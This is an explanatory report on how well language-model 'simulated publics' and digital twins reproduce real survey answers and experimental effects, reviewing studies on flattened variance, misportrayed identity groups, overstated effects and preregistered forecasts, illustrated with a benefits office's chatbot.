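In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured flattening and exaggeration together. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each description gave the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 statements about their personal values, such as how much they care about nature. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

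Suchecki and Florès calculated how much of the variation in both people's and models' answers the 31 attributes could predict. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the total variance of the human answers set to 1.

| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
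| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, and taking the square root gives a spread ratio of about 0.93. The totals are close because two errors nearly cancel. Simulated people with different profiles are about 1.8 times as far apart as in the human data ($\sqrt{0.617/0.192}$), while those with the same profile have only about 0.56 of the real spread ($\sqrt{0.255/0.808}$). Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the profile determines a simulated answer much more strongly than a real one. A researcher who checked only the total ratio would wrongly conclude that the simulation had preserved people's disagreement.

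The models' answers also depended on different parts of the profile than people's answers did. When a personal value resembled the question, it tended to dominate the model's answer. On whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's. The best predictor for people was their country, which has no obvious connection to the question's wording. If the benefits office wrote "finds new technology difficult" in a claimant's profile, that phrase might decide the simulated claimant's answer about the chatbot, although many people who find technology difficult would still prefer a chatbot to an hour on hold.

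Asking a model the same questions repeatedly does not restore the variety missing from its answers. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

The amount of flattening differs widely between studies and questions. In Lam and colleagues' simulation of Singaporeans, the standard deviation of the answers averaged only 23% to 24% of the real one, far less than with either model in the European data. The exception was homosexuality, where the figure was 66% to 70%. Lam and colleagues suggest that the models identify it as Singapore's one live moral controversy. If so, models may reproduce disagreement best on questions that people have already argued about in public, and no one has yet argued in public about a chatbot that hasn't been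 announced.

Simulated publics can also leave out people who have no interest in politics. In the European survey, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated respondents. A council that simulates reactions to an AI policy could easily overestimate how many residents will follow the issue.

### Answering as outsiders would

Multiple-choice answers can reveal flattening and exaggeration, but misportrayal is easier to see when people explain themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson therefore asked open questions in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

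The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, they collected answers from people who have it and from outsiders who imitated it. They then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna (a model without the usual safety training) answer as someone with that identity, collecting 100 answers for each identity and question. One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society. Others concerned political issues on which opinions differ between groups, such as immigration and health care, or asked whether a message was offensive.

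Wang and colleagues tested whether four models' answers were closer to those of insiders or outsiders, using six measures that included shared words and similarity of meaning. This gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question about life in America. The models were reliably closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons for each group, the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people and in 26 or 27 for women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The researchers saw no such effect in the judgements about offensive messages, where identity made little difference to the answers.

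For example, one GPT-4 answer, written in the voice of a person with impaired vision, explained that person's views on immigration by "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well think of this, but a blind person would be more likely to talk about the policy itself.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that people seldom state their own identity when they write, so a text containing the words "a blind person" is often by someone who isn't blind. This also explains why the largest effect was for White people, who rarely describe themselves as White. The explanation applies easily to benefit claimants. Much of what newspapers and politicians publish about them comes from people who don't claim benefits, and a claimant who complains online about a form may never mention that she receives them.

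All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Out of five possible categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. This comparison is not quite fair, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models'. The measures based on wording and meaning don't have that problem, and they mostly also show less variety in the models' answers.

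The study also tested three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, though not all the way. It worked less well for White men and women.
- **More randomness.** The researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. By the time its vocabulary was as varied as people's, it was writing nonsense, and the range of meanings was still too narrow.
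- **Descriptions without sensitive traits.** For brainstorming, short descriptions of hobbies, pets and tastes produced at least as wide a range of answers as race, gender or age did.

The third remedy is the most useful for planning an AI product. One of the brainstorming questions was about chatbots in therapy, and an office could use the same approach to collect possible complaints about its own chatbot. "She shares a phone with her son" is more likely to suggest a practical problem than "she is a Black woman". However, Wang and colleagues did not compare the brainstorming answers with people's, so the list will be varied but may not contain the complaints people make.

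The models are from 2023, and the measures show only which set of answers a model resembles more, not how many percentage points a simulated poll would be off. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults as long as developers train them on ordinary web text in the same way. The 2026 results on over-determination support this for flattening, but for misportrayal, repeating the study with current models would be more convincing than the argument.

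### Which groups fare worst

The groups that a simulation predicts worst are hard to guess in advance. Pew's twins had especially large errors for Republicans and for Black adults, two groups whose politics differ sharply. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes work by Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who found that the groups a model favours change arbitrarily from topic to topic, a pattern they call "machine bias". If that is right, a researcher can't measure a model's error for pensioners on climate change and use it to correct pensioners' simulated views on chatbots.

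Papers that report success often don't check for such errors. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups. It classed 29% as concluding that models do, 34% that they do in part and 32% that they don't. Among the favourable papers, 30% neither compared several demographic categories nor looked at the groups within one. About 35% of the favourable papers drew conclusions about gender without listing the genders studied, and 47% did the same for race. Of the papers that listed their groups, fewer than half included marginalised ones.

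Papers that described their population less precisely tended to reach more favourable conclusions. Conclusions were favourable in 45% of papers that named no target population, 22% of papers explicitly about the United States, and 11% of the nine papers about the whole world.

The 29% doesn't measure how often simulated surveys work, because only 23% of the papers were about simulation, while 43% were about models that give advice, and Sen and colleagues counted a paper as favourable if it reported a successful method for reducing bias. The review also covers papers only up to the end of November 2024. Readers can still use it as a reason to ask any vendor exactly which groups it checked the answers for.

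### What detailed data about real people adds

All the simulations in this section so far describe people by identities, traits or short statements. Digital twins are the obvious alternative, since a model given two hours of a claimant's own words has less need to rely on what people say about claimants.

Park and colleagues tested this with their 1,052 interviewed Americans, using Claude Opus 5.5. The model had to predict each person's answers to 150 core questions from the General Social Survey without seeing them. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked them again two weeks later and used their consistency as a realistic upper limit. The second column of the table gives the share of answers that the model predicted exactly. The third divides that share by people's consistency, which is the usual way to report such results. The last shows how much of the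 gap between always guessing the most common answer and the upper limit each method closes.

| Method | Exact matches | Relative to people's own consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
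| Twin from both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The 92% makes the predictions look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The 67% is a fairer measure and still a strong result. It also shows how little demographic traits help predict individuals' answers.

The richer twins also reduced several group errors. Their spread ratio was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for twins built from traits. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2. The gap between racial groups, which was already small, did not shrink reliably, and interviews alone made it 1.8 points larger.

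The extra information did not help predict behaviour either. Participants also played five games in which they could keep, share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People seem to describe their values in an interview without revealing how they will act when money is at stake.

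*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers used the twins from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), whose human counterparts had spent an average of 2.42 hours each answering questions. They invited these people back for 19 new studies and gave the same tasks to their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. The studies involved 1,784 people and compared 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

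Their measure of accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. An accuracy of 0.75 means the twins' answers are off by 2.5 points on average on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (generic model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
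| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and did not reliably improve it over a model given only 14 traits. They improved the correlation more. Like the compressed simulation of the five residents, the twins were better at ranking people than at predicting their answers. A benefits office could use such twins to guess which claimants are more likely to need help with the chatbot, but not to estimate how many will need it.

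The twins' average was also inaccurate, differing from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from surveying roughly ten people.

The "funhouse mirrors" in the title refer to five distortions. Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They stayed close to demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers were too rational and too well informed, often showing perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. They also had ideological leanings, including one about technology.

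The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They also marked creative ideas down for coming from a human. This is direct evidence of a pro-AI bias, which earlier work on salary estimates had only suggested. But it conflicts with the European survey, in which simulated workers were too hostile to a set of workplace uses of AI that included selecting job applicants. The two studies differ in country, model, questions and the data behind each respondent, and any of these could explain the conflict. For now, a company can't assume that a simulated public is too friendly or too hostile towards AI and adjust the results accordingly.

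### Why the two studies of twins seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Peng and colleagues recount that the first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins gave an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of people's own consistency, which sounds impressive. Their own test gave a slightly higher 74.8% on the same measure, but that sounds disappointing next to the 73.4% scored by a generic model, a baseline the first test didn't have.

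How accurate a twin appears also depends on how researchers calculate the correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Park's study correlated each person's answers with the twin's across questions, while their own study correlated answers across people for each question. Suppose Ana rates a human adviser 9, the office's website 6 and the chatbot 2, and Ben rates them 8, 4 and 1. If both of their twins answer 8, 5 and 2, each twin correlates almost perfectly with its person across the three questions, but the twins' identical answers give no information about how Ana differs from Ben.

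These points don't explain everything. Park's best twins beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, and they could only do that by distinguishing between people. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng's tests and got the opposite result. In Peng's study, twins with full data were closer to the generic model than to the people they simulated. In Park's, the best twins matched the generic model on 64% of answers and the real person on 73%.

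The topics of the questions probably explain much of the remaining difference. Park's twins predicted opinions on politics, religion, family and institutions from interviews and surveys on many of the same topics. The researchers removed questions that overlapped directly, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng's twins had to predict responses to news articles and job advertisements that the participants had not been shown before, using their personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices.

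Peng and colleagues tested how well those 500 answers could predict new ones by training a conventional statistical program on them, together with real answers to each new question. Even when the program was trained on 650 people, its predictions correlated less than 0.29 with the answers of people outside the training set. The twins, which had no answers to the new question, did about as well as the program trained on 180 people. The language model was therefore using the 500 answers reasonably well, but those answers contained little information about the new question.

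A better model may also have helped Park's twins, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their versions got a correlation above 0.232. The model is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although they did not test Opus 5.5.

The two studies agree about behaviour more than their titles suggest. Both found that twins were too rational even with detailed data, and neither found that such data made predictions of economic choices dependable. Twins should be most useful to the benefits office when the new question is close to what people have already discussed. An interview about past dealings with the office might reveal who would distrust a chatbot, but a personality test probably would not. Both may fail to reveal who will give up on a claim when the chatbot misunderstands them.

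### When a small group decides the reaction

The people whom an AI system harms are often a small part of those it affects. Suppose 2,000 of the county's claimants have impaired vision, and the chatbot doesn't work with the software that reads their screens aloud. Only 5% of them approve of it, compared with about 42% of other claimants, which gives the 38% for claimants as a whole. A simulation that misses the problem gives them 42% too. Its error for this group is 37 points, but the group is 2% of the county's adults, so the error in the county's total is

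$$0.02 \times 37 \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

Even a perfectly conducted poll of 1,000 people would be off by more than that on average, so comparing overall approval could not reveal the mistake. But if a fifth of these claimants organise, they would account for all 400 protesters in the earlier example.

An ordinary poll has a similar weakness, because a sample of 1,000 adults would include only about 20 people from this group. Simulating 2,000 claimants with impaired vision would cost almost nothing, but it would only repeat outsiders' views more often, because this is one of the identities for which the answers from Wang's models most resembled those of outsiders. Asking 30 randomly chosen members of the real group would estimate the group's approval to within about 3 points on average, and some of them would mention the screen reader.

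A simulation could match the percentages on every question and still include no one who closely resembles some of the real respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers. For each real respondent, they found the most similar simulated one and measured the distance between them. They then took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a match and divided it by the same measure among real people. The resulting score is 1 if the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would. A higher score means the simulation leaves some people without a close match.

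Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the real percentages on each question, the scores improved but stayed between 1.13 and 1.23. The people most likely to be missing are those with unusual combinations of views, such as a claimant who likes technology and trusts the government but opposes this chatbot because a computer error once stopped her payments. She may be the most persuasive person in a debate about an AI system.

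Twins would represent her only if she had taken part in the interviews. Peng's participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and anyone who completes hours of online questionnaires can probably use a chatbot. Claimants who can't use one are likely to be missing from the data used for the simulation.

A model may lose more minority views when it summarises the results. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 real opinions on each question and had language models summarise them. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. An official who reads only a summary of thousands of simulated comments could therefore miss a complaint about screen readers, even if a simulated claimant had made it.

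## Experiments and forecasts made before the answer was known

A benefits office that installs a chatbot wants to know how claimants will respond to the change. Randomised experiments are a better test than polls of whether a model can predict such responses, because experiments measure the effect of a change.

### Seventy survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the largest test of this kind. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured treatment effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants had read and the question that followed, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in each condition, then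 predicted the treatment effect by subtracting one condition's average answer from the other's.

The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. *Nature* published an updated version in 2026, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants and also found a strong correlation.

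The sizes of the predicted effects were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose the benefits office tests five notices about its chatbot, which change approval by 8, 5, 3, 1 and −2 points, and a model predicts 16, 10, 6, 2 and −4. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 3.8 points. Someone who predicted that none of the notices would have any effect would also be off by 3.8 points on average. This is true whenever a prediction is double the true effect τ:

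$$|2\tau - \tau| = |\tau - 0|$$

The office could use the model to choose the best notice, but the model's estimate of that notice's effect would be as far off as a guess of zero. Halving the predictions would correct them in this example, but the office would only know to do so because other people had run real experiments. The right factor for notices about chatbots may also differ from the average for 70 studies on other subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of calibration with using simulations only to choose what to test.

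Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This is what one would expect if people and models make different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts have the same typical error e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

$$e\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two estimates each have a typical error of 4 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by about 3.5 points. Using a second copy of the same model would help much less, because its errors would be almost the same as the first's.

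The correlation of 0.85 comes from pooling effects from many experiments, and some of it probably comes from the model predicting which subjects people change their minds about easily. An office choosing between five notices about one chatbot needs the model to rank treatments within a single subject. Megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome at once, are a better guide to how well it does this. The *Nature* version includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations for these were lower than in the main archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

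Language models can predict the results of a single complicated study very well. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so accuracy on this task rose sharply between two generations of models.

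Accuracy is more uneven for experiments outside surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had models predict the conclusions of experiments on behaviour in real settings. Accuracy was close to 100% for 71% of the conclusions and close to 0% for another 18%. For that 18%, a model made the same wrong prediction nearly every time, whereas guessing would sometimes have been right. Repeating the simulation would therefore not reveal the error.

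Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who read a short text and then answered questions. A benefits claimant might be reacting to a chatbot that has misread her tenancy agreement twice, and a prompt can't fully convey that experience. The predictions may also work best for groups other than those a benefits office most needs to understand. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did well across demographic groups overall but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins had unusually large errors for Republicans, so the higher accuracy for that group doesn't hold across tasks.

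A model that predicts effects well can also be misused. The *Nature* paper tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. According to Bickley, a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a list. A company could similarly use a model to find the announcement that best calms opposition to a bad product.

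Models newer than GPT-4 are harder to test because their training data include more recent studies and some of them search the web, according to Hewitt, who is quoted in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) simulated an experiment with 4,003 Americans, some of whom learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, so a correct prediction from that model could be recall instead of a forecast.

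### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A company with no experiment to check its simulation against might instead compare simulated customers' answers with real customers' answers before a launch. If the answers are similar, the company may trust the simulation to predict the launch's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this assumption with a climate experiment of 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment compared 11 interventions, such as telling people about the scientific consensus or asking them to imagine their future selves. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100.

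Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate every participant, and compared the results with two kinds of regression fitted to real answers. They also tried one prompt that gave the models the answers of similar people as examples, and another that had them reason step by step using a psychological theory in which values shape beliefs, and beliefs shape a sense of obligation to act.

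| Method | Average error in individual answers (points) | Average error in treatment effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, ordinary prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models with examples | 22.8 to 25.0 | Higher than with the ordinary prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models with the theory | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

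With an ordinary prompt, the language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting people's answers, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. An error of 9 points could hide the 8-point gain in support from the benefits office's promise of human review, or make it look like a loss.

The examples made the simulated answers more realistic and the predicted effects worse. For Claude, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let b₀ be the simulation's bias for people who saw no message and b₁ its bias for people who did. The error in the predicted effect is

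$$\text{predicted effect} - \text{real effect} = b_1 - b_0$$

Equal biases cancel, as in the earlier example of the office's notice. If both biases start at 10 points and a better prompt reduces only b₀, to 2, the answers are more accurate on average, but the estimated effect is now off by 8 points. Li and Ji chose their prompts using only people who had seen no intervention, as a company would have to do before a launch. A company using that test would have picked the examples and might have rejected the theory, which gave much more accurate estimates of the effects.

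Realistic simulated answers in a country were also a poor guide to whether the predicted effects there were accurate. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, the top ten countries for accurate answers and the top ten for accurate effects shared three countries. Two random lists of ten from 62 countries would share 1.6 on average.

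Environmental action had the largest errors. Belief in climate change correlated 0.11 with action among the human participants, but in GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory. The simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than the real ones did. A simulation with the same error would predict that claimants who dislike the benefits office's chatbot will avoid it, although some of them will use it every week because they find queuing at the counter worse.

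Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to see whether the models responded to their content. When they reversed the argument for a scientific consensus, the predicted effect on belief fell by 4.49 points, as it should. But when they only removed the persuasive content, the predicted effect on action rose by 3.46 points. Warning the models that behaviour changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error for the consensus message by about 2 points but increased it by 8 for the exercise about future selves.

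These results are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues, because the two teams used different measures and a model can rank effects correctly while getting their sizes badly wrong. The climate study also used small, old models, and a stronger one might make smaller errors. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real answers, as did the trained programs in earlier tests. The gap between realism and accuracy is harder to dismiss, because Li and Ji found it again in two other experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and one with 14,837 people in 27 countries, and because the equation for the error applies to a model of any size.

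### Will people say they would buy it?

The closest evidence on reactions to products is the test on 57 consumer surveys mentioned earlier. Suchecki and Florès attribute it to Maier and colleagues (2025), who compared simulated answers with 9,300 human ones on whether people would buy various personal-care products. The simulated customer replies in words, such as "I might try it if it were cheaper", rather than with a number. A program then compares the meaning of the reply with reference statements for each point on the scale. A reply that falls between two statements counts partly towards each, so the answers are less likely to cluster on a single number.

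The simulated ranking of products reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability, the agreement expected between two surveys of real people about the same products. The distributions of answers also looked realistic, with a similarity above 0.85, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative shares. Similarity that high still allows fairly large errors. If 42% of real people say they would probably or definitely buy a product and the simulation predicts 55%, the similarity can still be 0.87.

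PyMC Labs, a data-science firm that offers the method to clients, developed it with Colgate-Palmolive, which sells many such products and would like cheaper surveys. Both companies have reasons to welcome a good result. The result may still be right, but an independent test on products from another industry would be more persuasive.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to AI products. People have written countless reviews of toothpaste and shampoo, and a new product differs from the old ones in a few familiar ways. Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, doubts that language models are the right tool for predicting product preferences. She argues that someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad will probably distrust other technology, but someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. Reactions to a chatbot involve both kinds of judgement. A person's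 other opinions may predict whether they distrust automation, but may not predict whether they like a particular chatbot's tone.

The surveys also recorded purchase intentions rather than purchases. People can say they will use a free chatbot without committing to anything, and they can stop using it after one bad answer.

### Predictions recorded in advance

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested simulations on the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents of the city and the surrounding county. They built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's traits and answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026 they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The survey team then interviewed 1,161 people, so the model could not have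 memorised their answers.

Bafna and colleagues wanted to know whether simulations could help choose survey questions, so they ranked questions by their average answer, by how much they divided people, and by how much answers differed between groups. They compared the simulated and real rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same. Since a different sample of people would give a slightly different order, they also split the real respondents at random into two halves and compared the two halves' rankings.

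| Ranking of questions by | Simulation compared with half of the residents | One half of the residents compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.51 | 0.55 |
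| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The results for average answers and for the city and county are good. Two simple statistical methods that used the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 on average answers, so the model contributed something beyond the older data. When Bafna and colleagues left out ten questions that the survey had asked in 2024, the correlation for averages with the full sample rose from 0.71 to 0.80. This is the best evidence so far that a simulation can provide useful information about a question nobody has asked before.

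With only 22 questions, however, the true correlation for averages could plausibly lie between 0.34 and 0.90. A coding error also left some valid simulated answers out of the registered predictions. As registered, three of the six main predictions passed the thresholds the researchers had set. After the researchers corrected the error, without generating any new answers, the employment prediction passed too, making four.

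The simulation often got the answers wrong even where it got the ranking right. For 20 of the 22 questions, the simulated distribution differed reliably from the real one. Among simulated residents, 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood that 56% of real residents couldn't judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fear of deportation was 0.02 in the simulation and 0.16 among real residents. An office using these simulated residents to look for serious worries would have missed the fear of deportation almost entirely.

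The survey had no question on a new product or policy, so it tests forecasts of opinion but not of how opinion changes. The *Silicon Sample Benchmark*, which Jan Pfänder set up in 2026, asks entrants to predict the results of a megastudy, an experiment that compares many treatments, before those results are revealed. Bafna and colleagues cite it as an example of a contest scored on data that the entrants can't see. All the treatments in a megastudy aim at the same outcome, so an entrant can't score well merely by knowing that people change their minds more easily about some subjects than others. The design therefore suits an office choosing between versions of a chatbot or of its announcement.

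Verasight also tested simulated voters on the 2026 Senate elections. Five weeks before the election, the company drew 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 states, had GPT-6-sol estimate how likely each was to vote for either party, and stored the results. The simulation's forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation predicted 9 of the 14 winners correctly, and the polls predicted 10.

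These errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. Their square splits into two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average lean})^2 + (\text{spread of the errors around that lean})^2$$

The simulation leaned 5.7 points too Republican and the polls 3.8. After removing this lean, the remaining errors had a spread of 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error therefore comes from the simulation's larger lean across all the states, and it was only slightly worse than the polls at telling states apart. One more correct winner out of 14 is no evidence of a real difference. Verasight also calculated the errors from preliminary returns. Still, the result fairly clearly contradicts any vendor's claim that simulated polls have overtaken real ones. Elections should be an easy case because votes follow party so closely,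 and the company had adjusted its simulated voters to match the 2024 result.

The errors were largest among young people, independents who lean to neither party and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Most people faced with a new AI product likewise have no earlier choice that a model could use to predict what they'll do.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A simulation could correctly predict the average reaction to a product and still miss the reaction that matters. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Users attached to GPT-4o's manner protested online, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

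We can't tell from the volume of posts what share of users felt this way, but it could have been small. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so one in a thousand would have been hundreds of thousands of people. A random poll of 1,000 users would include one of them on average and would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none.

Asking about the average effect wouldn't have helped either. Suppose that replacing the old model raises satisfaction by 0.1 points on a 10-point scale for 99.5% of users and lowers it by 8 points for the other 0.5%. The average change is

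$$0.995 \times 0.1 - 0.005 \times 8 \approx +0.06$$

A company with a simulation that predicted this perfectly would correctly expect its users to be slightly happier, but it would still face a protest. Actual simulated publics make the protest even harder to foresee, because models tend to leave out extreme answers, and a protest depends on the people who would give them.

Such feelings turn into a protest partly through social contact, too. People read one another's posts, discover that they aren't alone and agree on a demand, while simulated respondents usually answer separately. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a 2026 paper on reactions to social media, suggests that models can forecast to some extent how people respond to what others post. Modest accuracy about single reactions may not be enough to predict a protest, because an error in how readily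 people repeat a complaint grows with every repetition. If each complaint prompts 0.9 new ones on average, 100 initial complaints lead to about 1,000 in total, compared with 200 if each prompts 0.5.

### Designing a fair test

Testing a current model on the GPT-4o case would prove little, because its training data probably includes accounts of the protest. The test has to use the next withdrawal of a popular model, or a similar change, and researchers have to record their predictions before the company announces it.

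They should register the exact model version, the prompts, the program that processes the answers and the predictions with someone outside the company, and turn off web search. The coding error in the Baltimore study is a good reason to include the program and test it on invented data first. Each simulated user should answer once as if the old model were still available and once as if it were gone. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* likewise uses the same personas in both conditions. Without fixed personas, the language model may simulate a different sort of person when the prompt mentions a withdrawal, such as someone who already has a grievance, and the difference between the answers would no longer be an effect of the withdrawal.

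The company could withdraw the model from a random 1% of users two weeks before everyone else, then compare those users with the rest to measure the real effect on satisfaction and behaviour. This experiment wouldn't capture a protest that spreads only when everyone loses the model at once, so the researchers also need predictions for the full withdrawal. The table lists five things they could predict.

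| Prediction | How to measure the result | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average satisfaction | Survey of users with and without the old model | No change |
| Share of subscribers who cancel within 30 days | Account records | Cancellations after the last withdrawal |
| Share of the old model's heaviest users who strongly object | Survey of 1,000 such users | Interviews with 50 of them |
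| The most common objections | Readers sort real complaints without seeing the predictions | A list by the company's support staff |
| Whether the company restores the model within two weeks | Public announcement | Share of earlier withdrawals that companies reversed |

The baselines matter because the company could use any of them without a simulated public. Some are harder to beat than others. On 44 questions that the Baltimore survey repeated, the ranking of average answers in 2025 correlated 0.98 with the ranking in 2026, so an old result can be very hard to beat when the new case resembles it. Interviewing 50 people by phone is cheap, takes a few days, and is also informative. If 30% of heavy users strongly object, the estimate from a random sample of 50 will be off by about 5 points on average. A simulation with a larger error would be less useful than the interviews.

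Human forecasters should take part too, both alone and with the model. The researchers should also ask the model directly for percentages, which sometimes works better.

For numbers such as the cancellation rate, researchers can adapt SimBench's score by replacing the even guess with the baseline. The skill score is then 1 minus the ratio of the simulation's error to the baseline's error.

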